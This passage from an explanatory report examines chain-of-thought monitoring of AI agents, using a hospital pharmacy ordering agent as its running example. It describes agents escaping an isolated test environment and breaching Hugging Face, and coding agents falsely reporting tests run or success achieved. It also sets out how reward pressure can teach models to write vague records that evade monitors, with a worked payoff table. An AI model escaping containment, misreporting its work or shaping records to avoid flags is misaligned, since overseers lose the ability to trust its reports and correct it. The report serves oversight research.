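The score cannot exceed 1. Its weakness is that a monitor that blames the hint every time also gets 1, so it needs a companion measure that counts false alarms. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of Guan and colleagues' evaluations, scores the outcome tests in this way:

g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of good cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of 0 and therefore a g-mean of 0. In the pharmacy example, the g-mean is about 0.89 with the threshold at 70 and 0.92 with it at 40. It is higher at the lower threshold, even though that threshold produces six times as many alarms, because the g-mean does not account for how rare faults are. The measure is useful for comparing models, but the hospital still has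 to set its threshold according to the burden of each alarm.

The latest results are less encouraging than the early ones. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of previous OpenAI models. According to the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, the chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Monitorability with full context was also significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, across most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A full-context monitor also sees the model's actions, so seeing them did not make up for the loss.

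OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. An operator who moved from Sol to Astra might therefore have a better-behaved agent but a less informative record of what it does. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

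### OpenAI's claim about the Hugging Face breach

During an internal security test, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found evidence of their involvement on 20 July. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

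The claim is retrospective. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had focused on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one. The company expanded it after the incident, when it already knew what the agents had done, and it acknowledges that hindsight has made such behaviour easier to find in past records. A monitor that recognises a known incident may still miss the next one. The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many other times the monitor would have paged the security team in the same weeks.

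The case also does not show how much reading the system's reasoning would have added to reading its actions alone. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that another safeguard, which reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Conventional alarms had also gone off before the breach. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual network activity and staff traced it to one of the tests, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, then resumed its security tests on 7 July.

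These earlier alarms offer some support for reading the reasoning, because the people in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of what the agents were doing. A monitor that reported the agents' purpose might have persuaded the responders to stop the tests, though they might also have let the tests continue, as they did after the first two alarms.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

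Davies and Bearman describe chain-of-thought monitoring as a sequence of five conditions and propose something for developers to disclose about each. If an early condition fails, the later ones no longer matter, so when several measures worsen together, the one for the earliest condition shows where monitoring first broke down.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
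| The reasoning exists as text, and the model needs it for complex work | The model reasons in internal states instead | Raw reasoning and details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | The language becomes compressed or strange | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | The text does not reflect how the model reached its answer | Results from several kinds of test |
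| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the model evades it | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past |
| It adds to what the actions show | The reasoning becomes too poor to help, or action monitors catch up | Results with actions only, reasoning only and both |

Written reasoning can be lost gradually. Press reports say Astra's design keeps the chain of thought but lets the model do more of its reasoning without it. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. An operator would still see a chain of thought and might not notice that it contained less of the reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore ask for details of the model's design as well as access to its reasoning.

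Readability is easier to check. In a recent report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original. Davies and Bearman would score legibility with a language model whose ratings developers have calibrated against human ones. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) pairs legibility with coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning a person would need to reach the same result. A legible explanation can have almost no coverage, as when it reads only "Routine demand."

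The faithfulness condition is more contentious. *Learning to Be Monitored* points out that a chain of thought may be useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. A pharmacist who sees "600 a day" in the agent's reasoning has reason to check the shelf, whether or not that figure led to the order. Faithfulness matters more when investigators want to know why the agent acted, because an unfaithful account can mislead them about the cause.

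For an operator deciding whether to pay for a monitor, the last two conditions matter most. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully disclose the gain over reading actions alone and only partly disclose the other four items. But the developers use different tasks and measures, so a customer can't use the results to choose between their models. The five conditions are not meant to be exhaustive, although every failure Davies and Bearman found in the literature breaks at least one of them.

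Some supporters of monitoring think developers cannot yet rely heavily on it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what a developer would need for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It concludes that making such a case will first require significant technical advances, including ways to determine which dangerous things a model can do without writing any reasoning.

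### Separate honesty reports

Besides reading the chain of thought, which is a by-product of the work, an operator can ask the agent for an account after it has finished. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method for training models to give such an account, which the company calls a confession. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it for a report with three parts: the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, an analysis of whether it met each one, and a list of uncertainties and difficult judgements.

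During training, a separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on the task and reports it keeps the task reward and earns another for the report. In one example, OpenAI asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its length, to satisfy a grader that was bad at counting. In its report, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

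*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that can fool the grader of its main answers may still report on them honestly, because an honest admission is easy to write and verify. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader earns more reward on average. In the report, a lie might also succeed half the time, but honesty earns more if the grader accepts an honest admission more often than that. OpenAI tested this with the same weak grader for both outputs. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the main answers, while the reports became more accurate and came close to admitting every failure.

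OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. The share of violations the model failed to admit depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them half the time (4.4 ÷ 50), and 44% if it broke them in a tenth of cases. An operator needs to know this share for the agent's actual work. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and notes that the training was limited in scale.

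Most missed failures came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. This reflects well on the model's honesty, but it limits how much the reports can help the pharmacy. The pharmacy's agent believed that the wards had used 600 vials, so it would have reported that 4,200 vials met the instruction to keep a week's supply. The list of uncertainties would be more likely to expose the error, but only if the agent recognised the sudden jump as uncertain.

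Barak and colleagues also compared the reports with chains of thought on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor given the report often did worse than one given the chain of thought, though in some cases adding or substituting the report improved the result. They see the two as complementary. The reports work even when a model writes no chain of thought, but their rigid format may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

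Training may not be the only way to get an honest answer from a model. When Anthropic compared methods of getting models to answer honestly, simple prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) did better than more complicated techniques. Anthropic left open whether any of these methods works well enough for practical use.

### Making an annotation field checkable

An honesty report comes after the work, when the pharmacy's order has already been sent. Operators can use an annotation field to collect the agent's reason beforehand, and the recorder can hold the order until the agent has filled in the field. This helps only if the entry is specific enough that someone could show it to be false. "Routine demand" is too vague because no particular stock figure or order would contradict it.

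Barak and colleagues' work suggests a standard. They grade a report by whether it names the objective that the bad behaviour broke, mentions the behaviour elsewhere, expresses uncertainty about it, leaves it out, or denies it. A report earns the best grade for a real failure only if it connects the behaviour to the objective. OpenAI's format for the reports also requires a reason beside each result. For the pharmacy, an annotation field on the same lines could look like this:

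| Part of the entry | What the agent writes | What a reader can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep a week's supply | The hospital's instruction |
| Figures | Stock was 680 a day ago and is 80 now | The database and a shelf count |
| Inference | The wards used 600 vials in one day | The wards' own records, which show 60 |
| Calculation | 600 × 7 = 4,200; the usual order is 420 | Earlier orders |
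| Not checked | Whether all 600 vials went to the wards | Transfer records |

This entry can give the pharmacist what is needed to catch a mistake that the agent has not detected. The agent has to record figures, and a tenfold jump would be rare in a correct order, so its likelihood ratio would be well above 1. Ordinary software could make most of the comparisons and show a person only the entries that don't match another record.

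The hospital should also have the recorder fill in whatever it can obtain without the agent, such as the stock figures and the usual order. The agent then only has to supply its inference and list what it did not check. The pharmacy's error lay in those two parts, and no other record in the example contains them.

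## The case that records lose value when they affect the system's reward

An annotation field where the pharmacy's agent records its figures may work well when the hospital first introduces it. Suppose the agent's vendor then notes which orders the pharmacists queried, and trains the next version of the agent to attract fewer queries. The agent can do this by ordering better or by writing entries that give a pharmacist less to question, and the hospital can't tell which from the lower count of queries alone.

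On the third view, any record can lose value if it affects whether a system earns reward, wins approval or stays in use. Training and selection push a system towards whatever scores well, which researchers call optimisation pressure. If the record is part of the score, this pressure changes the record too. The record may have been an excellent guide at first, and people may have started acting on it for that reason.

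### Measures that become targets

The idea began in monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that Central Bank Online reposted without a signature, describes how central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation by targeting the amount of money in the economy. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The account calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, so Goodhart's law describes a common pattern but doesn't specify how quickly a measure decays.

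A statistical regularity can be real when people measure it, but *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it depends on the institutions in place when the data was collected. If an operator tests a monitor before attaching any consequences to it, and the monitor catches 80 of 100 faulty orders, that figure describes an agent with nothing to gain from writing its records differently.

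Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, widened Goodhart's law to "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities, she wrote that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". Her example was the 2:1, an upper second-class degree. The more people expect students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

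Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, adds that audit uses visibility both as a source of knowledge and as an instrument of control. The hospital does this when it uses the same annotation field to learn why the agent placed an order and to decide whether the agent passes.

Authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it and may tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success, according to Central Bank Online. A vendor that has promised the hospital fewer queries likewise has little reason to investigate why the queries stopped.

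### Organisations that make themselves auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described the same process in whole organisations. His *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997) argues that political demands for accountability spread auditing through public life, and that audits often harm the organisations they examine by imposing values of their own. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he writes that organisations and their members "change themselves, in order to be ready for audit".

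*Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026) recalls how British schools, universities and charities prepared for inspection by creating paper trails, records and minutes. As academics, Shore and Wright felt that the new measures drew them away from teaching, research and the care of students. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher-education think tank HEPI, describes research that found academics and managers adjusting publication lists, research topics and teaching indicators to suit the metrics. Some did so defensively, to survive in a demanding system.

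Records made for an auditor can be entirely accurate and still be weaker evidence of how decisions were made. If committees take minutes because an inspector will ask for them, careless committees produce good minutes too, so the inspector can no longer infer from good minutes that a committee decided carefully.

In the 2019 paper, Power also argues that accounting can make a value visible and give people a way to act on it. He cites the cost of patient care, an idea that health economists had promoted but hospitals could not use until accountants measured it. Asking the pharmacy's agent to list what it did not check might similarly lead to more checking. The orders could then improve while the record becomes a worse guide to the errors that remain.

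### Reports that an overseer will accept

University staff know what their auditors want, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows how training could produce a similar result without the system planning it. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. If a sequence would replace the diamond with a fake, this predictor may represent the swap internally even though the predicted image looks fine. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

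This training could produce two very different reporters. A "direct translator" answers from the predictor's own information, giving "what the human should believe". A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. The developers can only train on cases where people are confident of the truth. In those cases both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score, so training does not favor the direct translator, which is the honest one.

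Labelling errors make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 20 wrong. The direct translator agrees with 980 of the labels. The human simulator, which repeats what people believe, agrees with all 1,000, including the wrong ones, so training favours it.

Suppose a later version of the pharmacy agent has read a delivery note showing that the 540 vials were a different medicine. A reviewer who sees only the stock database asks whether the wards used 600 vials. A direct translator would answer no, but a human simulator would answer yes, and the reviewer would mark that answer correct.

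This is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to tell the reporters apart by rejecting any whose internal workings are useful for predicting what a person will believe, because a human simulator would need such workings.

### A model of the reward

A small invented model shows how a penalty can damage a record. Suppose the pharmacy's agent can skip its check of the transfer records, a shortcut that gains it 10 points of reward. If a monitor flags the order, the agent loses 20. The average value of the shortcut is:

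value = gain − (probability of a flag × cost of a flag)

The monitor reads the agent's own account, so the probability depends on how the agent writes.

| What the agent does | Probability of a flag | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and records it plainly | 0.8 | 10 − 0.8 × 20 | −6 |
| Takes the shortcut and records it vaguely | 0.1 | 10 − 0.1 × 20 | +8 |
| Takes no shortcut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

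Training that favours the highest value selects the shortcut with the vague record. Without the penalty, the shortcut would be worth 10 however the agent described it. The hospital would also mistake the result for a great improvement in the agent's conduct, because flags would fall from 800 to 100 for every 1,000 shortcuts.

A harsher penalty deters the vaguely recorded shortcut only once it reaches 100 points per flag, and by then it also lowers the reward for honest work. Suppose the monitor also flags 5% of sound orders with plain records and 1% of those with vague ones. At 150 points per flag, the agent no longer gains from the shortcut, but a sound order loses 7.5 points on average with a plain record and only 1.5 with a vague one. An agent that never takes a shortcut now has a reason to write less, much like the defensive academics in the research that HEPI published. *Designing Effective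 Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in training, where increasing the monitor's share of the reward raises the risk that the model learns to satisfy the monitor.

At those rates, vague records also make the absence of a flag almost uninformative. With plain records, an unflagged order has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which is fairly reassuring. With vague records, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91.

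Suppose instead that flags come only from independent evidence, such as shelf counts and the neighbouring hospital's receipts, and that this evidence exposes the shortcut with a probability of 0.6 whatever the agent writes. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −2 whether the record is plain or vague, so the agent does best by not taking it. The independent evidence catches fewer shortcuts than the plain record did, but it deters them because the agent cannot lower its chance of being caught by changing its wording.

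If the hospital uses both sources, and they are independent and either can trigger a penalty, the probability of a flag is 0.92 with a plain record and 0.64 with a vague one. The shortcut then has an expected value of −8.4 or −2.8 points respectively, so the agent no longer gains by taking it. But when the agent does take it, a vague record still reduces the expected loss by 5.6 points, so training still favours vague records. To remove that incentive, the hospital has to leave the record out of the penalty.

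Independent evidence must also expose the shortcut more than half the time to deter it, given a gain of 10 and a penalty of 20. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), a mathematical analysis of repeated monitoring of an AI agent, shows how several weak signals can add up. In its example, one signal exposes a certain kind of deviation 40% of the time, and two independent signals 64% of the time. At those rates, adding the second signal in the pharmacy would change the value of the shortcut from +2 to −2.8. The paper also accounts for the delay while signals accumulate, which weakens the deterrent.

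All these figures are for the case where training finds the best option, which it may not. The model shows which way training pushes the system, but not how fast the system changes.

### What the reader no longer learns

The vague record is only one way for a reader to lose information. Six losses call for different comparisons.

| Loss | What the reader no longer learns | What the operator could compare |
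|---|---|---|
| Omission | Whether a step happened, or whether anything was in doubt | The agent's report with the event log, and the log with invoices |
| Generic reasons | What made this decision different from others | The reasons given for very different orders, to see whether they match |
| Excess volume | Which entry matters | The length of the record with the difficulty of the task, and the time reviewers need now with the time they needed before |
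| Plausible but wrong reasons | What really produced the decision | The stated reason with outside facts, and the decision with one made when that reason is absent |
| Decisions made outside the record | That there was a choice, and what it rested on | The decision with what the recorded information could support, and the log with other parties' records |
| Altered entries | What the record originally contained | The current log with a copy or hash that an outside party holds |

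These losses can happen without any intention to hide anything. A system rewarded for brief reports can drop the lines that caused queries, and one rewarded for thoroughness can bury them in detail. Reviewers who approve explanations that sound familiar will get more of them, whether or not they are true. A vendor may move a calculation into a faster component that keeps no log, and a maintenance program may overwrite old entries with standard wording.

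Something similar happens in science. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) cites work by Smaldino and McElreath, who described the spread of bad research as a kind of natural selection. Methods that yield many publications help laboratories prosper, and other laboratories copy those methods, which can happen even when every scientist involved is sincere.

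An operator can create the same pressure without training anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against automatically repeating a task until the monitor gives no warning. Suppose 100 orders involve the shortcut, half with plain records and half with vague ones. The hospital's software replaces every flagged order with a new attempt. At the flag rates in the model, 10 of the plain records and 45 of the vague ones pass. Vague records then make up 82% of what the hospital accepted from that batch, up from half of what the agent wrote. The retries filter out the records that would have been most useful. The paper recommends sending flagged runs to a person instead.

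Most of the comparisons in the table are more useful when the operator repeats them. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models trained for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between the training score and a better measure of quality over a moving window. A correlation near 1 means that the two still rise and fall together, and a drift towards 0 is a sign that the score no longer measures what it should. The hospital could do this by rating how sound each month's records appear and independently checking a sample of the orders. Faults are rare, however, and if 1% of orders are faulty, a random sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of containing any. The hospital would therefore need a larger sample or extra checks on unusual orders.

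Simple checks can miss reasons that are plausible but wrong. *Better Call Reward* also tests whether a legal citation has a possible volume, year and page number. This catches some impossible citations, but a well-formed citation of a nonexistent case will pass.

### Keeping records out of the reward

People who want to read the system's own account can reasonably reply that if the pressure comes from rewarding the record, operators can stop rewarding it. Operators can still read the chain of thought and the annotations but base rewards on independent evidence, as in the version of the model where vagueness gained nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises people who use a model hosted by someone else to keep the monitor's verdict away from anything that the model or a selection process optimises. Operators who do this forgo any improvement that mild feedback on the record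 might have brought.

This would remove most of the direct pressure, but only if the operator controls what the system learns from. The hospital doesn't train its agent, and the vendor might use pharmacists' queries as training data unless the contract forbids it. The hospital might also renew the contract of whichever vendor's agent raises the fewest alarms, which would reward unalarming records even if they were never used in training.

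It also assumes that training on other text doesn't affect the chain of thought. The same model usually writes the chain of thought and the final answer, so training on one can change the other. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* calls this feedback spillover. If developers penalise a model for mentioning cheating in its answers, the model may also mention it less in its reasoning while continuing to cheat. A hospital that rewards reassuring completion reports could therefore make the chain of thought less informative without scoring it.

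Even a record that doesn't affect the reward will influence what happens next, because people read it in order to act. Korbak and colleagues note that developers who use the chain of thought to find and repair weaknesses in training may put "evolutionary pressure" on it over several training runs. Because developers repair the faults they can see in the reasoning, the faults that survive into the next version are the ones that don't show. Developers could avoid this entirely only by never acting on the record, which would defeat its purpose.

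Finally, the reply needs evidence that the agent cannot influence. The figure of 0.6 holds only if the agent cannot affect the shelf count or the receipts. Christiano and colleagues favour having many separate sensors but doubt that these would be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated system, so they also want honest reports. Some decisions, such as the choice between suppliers, also leave little outside evidence of the reasons for them.

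Another answer is to reward informative records. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) argues that losing a readable chain of thought under pressure "need not be inevitable". It proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning helps predict its output, whatever that output is. The theoretical guarantee holds only if training adds relevant information to the reasoning and never removes any. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) pursues a related aim without using any monitor's verdict as feedback. It leaves open whether the gains would survive later training that pressures the model to avoid a monitor's flags.

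## Does the system's account match what it did and why?

An operator needs to know how accurate a system's account is today before asking how training changes it. The system's report of what it did is fairly easy to check, because anyone can compare it with the actions recorded in the event log. No log contains the reasons for a decision, so researchers have to test stated reasons by experiment.

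### Comparing reports with logs

As earlier sections noted, coding agents' reports refer to about one action in eleven, and a reader can recover about a fifth of the log from them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich obtained both figures from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. A session can include a stated plan, a log of tool calls and a final report. To compare the prose with the tool calls, they sorted the steps in each record into six types, such as reading a file, writing one and running a command.

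Suppose the pharmacy's vendor asks a coding agent to add a check for sudden jumps to the forecasting rule. The agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It then reads two files, makes two edits and reads a third file, but never runs the tests. In its report it writes that it edited the rule and ran the tests. Three of the study's measures are simple shares:

omission = 1 − (logged actions the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

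divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the same order ÷ all planned steps)

drift = share of reported steps that appear in order in the plan − share that appear in order in the log

Positive drift means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. The paper calls this "narrative repair". For recoverability, a language model reads only the report and lists the types of action the report implies. The score is 2pr ÷ (p + r), where p is the share of listed actions that are correct and r is the share of real actions on the list.

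| Measure | The vendor's coding agent | Average in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The report refers to one of five actions: 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 | 0.906 |
| Recoverability | One of two listed actions is correct, out of five real ones: 0.29 | 0.202 |
| Divergence | The log contains two of three planned steps: 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 0.357 |
| Drift | Both reported steps are in the plan, one is in the log: 1 − 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.105 (median 0) |

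The omission figure looks worse than it is because the study matches each claim to at most one action, so "Edited six files" counts as a reference to one edit. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. With those numbers, a report can't score below 0.93, however carefully the agent chose its claims.

A developer could not pick out bad sessions by how much their reports left out. Contrary to the paper's abstract, its regression does find a link between omission and later human correction, but a tiny one. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, which is far less than the standard deviation of 12.7 points across sessions.

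Drift matters more to a reader because agreement between a plan and a report looks like confirmation. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, but drift grew as execution departed from the plan (correlation 0.55). In the sessions that diverged most, the typical report was closer to the abandoned plan than to what the agent did. If a reader checks reports only against plans, some of the best matches will therefore come from sessions where the agent departed most from its plan.

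Part of that growth follows from how drift is calculated, however. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and drift cannot rise above zero. As planned steps go missing, the highest possible drift increases. The study controlled for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result, but this control doesn't remove the effect of missing steps. Repeating the calculation with reports shuffled between sessions would better show how much drift comes from the way agents write.

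### The check that failed

The researchers first matched claims with actions using simple rules, such as looking for a named file in the log. These rules were enough to decide about 45% of the claims. A language model judged most of the others. To test the model, the researchers coded 99 of its cases by hand without seeing its verdicts.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
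| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The model marked 66 claims as supported by the log, while the hand coders marked only 36. They agreed on 56% of cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the errors favoured the agent.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from the adjudicator's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support, and they regard it as a lower bound. The omission figure still holds, because a lenient adjudicator credits a report with too many actions rather than too few. The model that extracted steps from the agents' plans passed a separate check, scoring 0.81 against a preset threshold of 0.75.

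The hand coding showed that the language model adjudicator accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person with the same log rejected. Operators who plan to have a language model compare completion reports with logs may miss false claims in the same way, and would not know without a similar check by hand. The hand coding can't be used to estimate how often agents make false claims, because the sample contained only claims that the rules could not settle and the researchers drew it from each of the adjudicator's verdict categories.

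### Harmless summaries and misleading ones

An omission is misleading if knowing the missing fact would change what the reader does, and harmless otherwise. For example, a log that leaves out that the agent never ran the tests is misleading, because a developer who knew this would run them before releasing the code.

The study includes both accurate and inaccurate reports. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no command that would run them. Another claimed to have created a pull request, a formal proposal to merge new code, but had only inspected existing work. In contrast, "Committed merge resolution" was a fair summary of a long series of logged commands. It omitted most of the steps but would not have misled a reader who relied on it.

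Omission scores can't make this distinction because they count every action equally. A report that leaves out the deletion of a folder and everything in it gets the same score as one that leaves out a file search. In the collection, 1,148 tool calls (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that, like this deletion, are hard to undo. An operator would learn more from comparing the report with those few commands than from the overall percentage.

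In the reports, 32% of claims concerned outcomes rather than actions. For these claims, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface look for an action that verified the outcome and mark the claim if there is none. Such an interface would mark the pharmacy agent's claim of "fully stocked for the week".

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, using a language model to extract and label them. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. Typically, the agent announced success and the developer's next message contradicted it. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

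That is 22.58% of complaints, and the share of all reports could be much lower or higher. Developers who believed a false report had no reason to object, so the count omits those reports. The study is also not independent of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's, because both use data from SWE-chat, the source of 5,785 of this study's sessions.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes, while episodes of all kinds became rarer per developer message. Tang and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in that share when they analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Command-line agents had the higher share (26.66% against 20.36%) and became more common in the later months, which may account for much of the trend.

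In 48% of the episodes in which the agent reported its work inaccurately, a developer could see that the report was wrong but could not tell why from the logs.

### The sceptics' case

An operator who wants to know why an agent made a decision mostly depends on what the agent writes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such text is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". On this view, an explanation is another model output, and it may sound right for the same reason a good answer does, without showing what caused the decision. The honesty reports that OpenAI trains models to write are also outputs in this sense.

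Even Korbak and colleagues, who favour monitoring, accept part of this. They write that when a user asks an ordinary model to think aloud, the resulting text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the best case, in which a chain of thought amounts to a log of the system's thoughts, and notes that this works only for systems that use the text to reason. If the pharmacy's agent settles on an order and then fills in the annotation field, the entry played no part in the decision.

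Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a later version of the paper, set out what a faithful explanation requires. For the agent's line "Use has risen to 600 a day. Order seven days' supply" to be faithful, the written step must affect the order. If someone changed 600 to 60 in the text, the agent should no longer order 4,200 vials. The order must also depend on this reasoning and not on something else, such as a habit of ordering ten times the usual amount when stock runs low. The text must disclose every factor critical to the decision, but not every internal computation. They also require sound reasoning, but less strictly.

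The way models compute is one reason to doubt that they meet these conditions. A transformer carries out many operations in parallel, while a written explanation presents one sequence. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

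Models can also reach the same answer in several ways. Tamera Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and it still answered 12. In other cases a model writes down a wrong intermediate result, then continues with the right one without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

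Barez and colleagues think people rely on written reasoning too readily, though they acknowledge that most of the evidence about internal computation comes from smaller models. Of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they classified 217 as building a method or a safety argument that would fail if the text were unfaithful. They classified 14 of 35 medical AI papers the same way.

### Planting a cause and looking for it

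Researchers rarely know what really caused a model's answer, so in the hint test, one of the intervention tests described earlier, they plant a cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue almost certainly had something to do with it. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue's influence:

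acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose text acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

If the cue changes 100 answers and 25 of the explanations acknowledge it, the rate is 25%. The rate leaves out answers that did not change.

The test goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations contained detailed arguments for the chosen answer but never mentioned the pattern.

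Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Young (2026) adds in *Lie to Me* that the unfaithful explanations in Chen and colleagues' results were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader can't take a detailed chain of thought as a sign of candour.

Young then repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of cue. It was 53.9% for cues that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency. An operator therefore can't assume that a rate measured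 for one model or one kind of influence applies to another.

The measurements are also uncertain. Young classified the same 10,276 explanations in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's test but 59% in one by James Chua and Owain Evans. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This pattern would help monitoring if it held more widely, but the experiment tested only one model on 445 puzzles.

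Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young infers that models recognise the cue's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A keyword search can't establish that, and it may also count mentions of a cue that made no difference. Still, the gap suggests that an operator who stores only the final answers loses most of the acknowledgements.

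### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a cue is not necessarily unfaithful, because any short text leaves things out. The explanation might correctly describe part of the real reasoning but omit the professor's opinion that prompted it.

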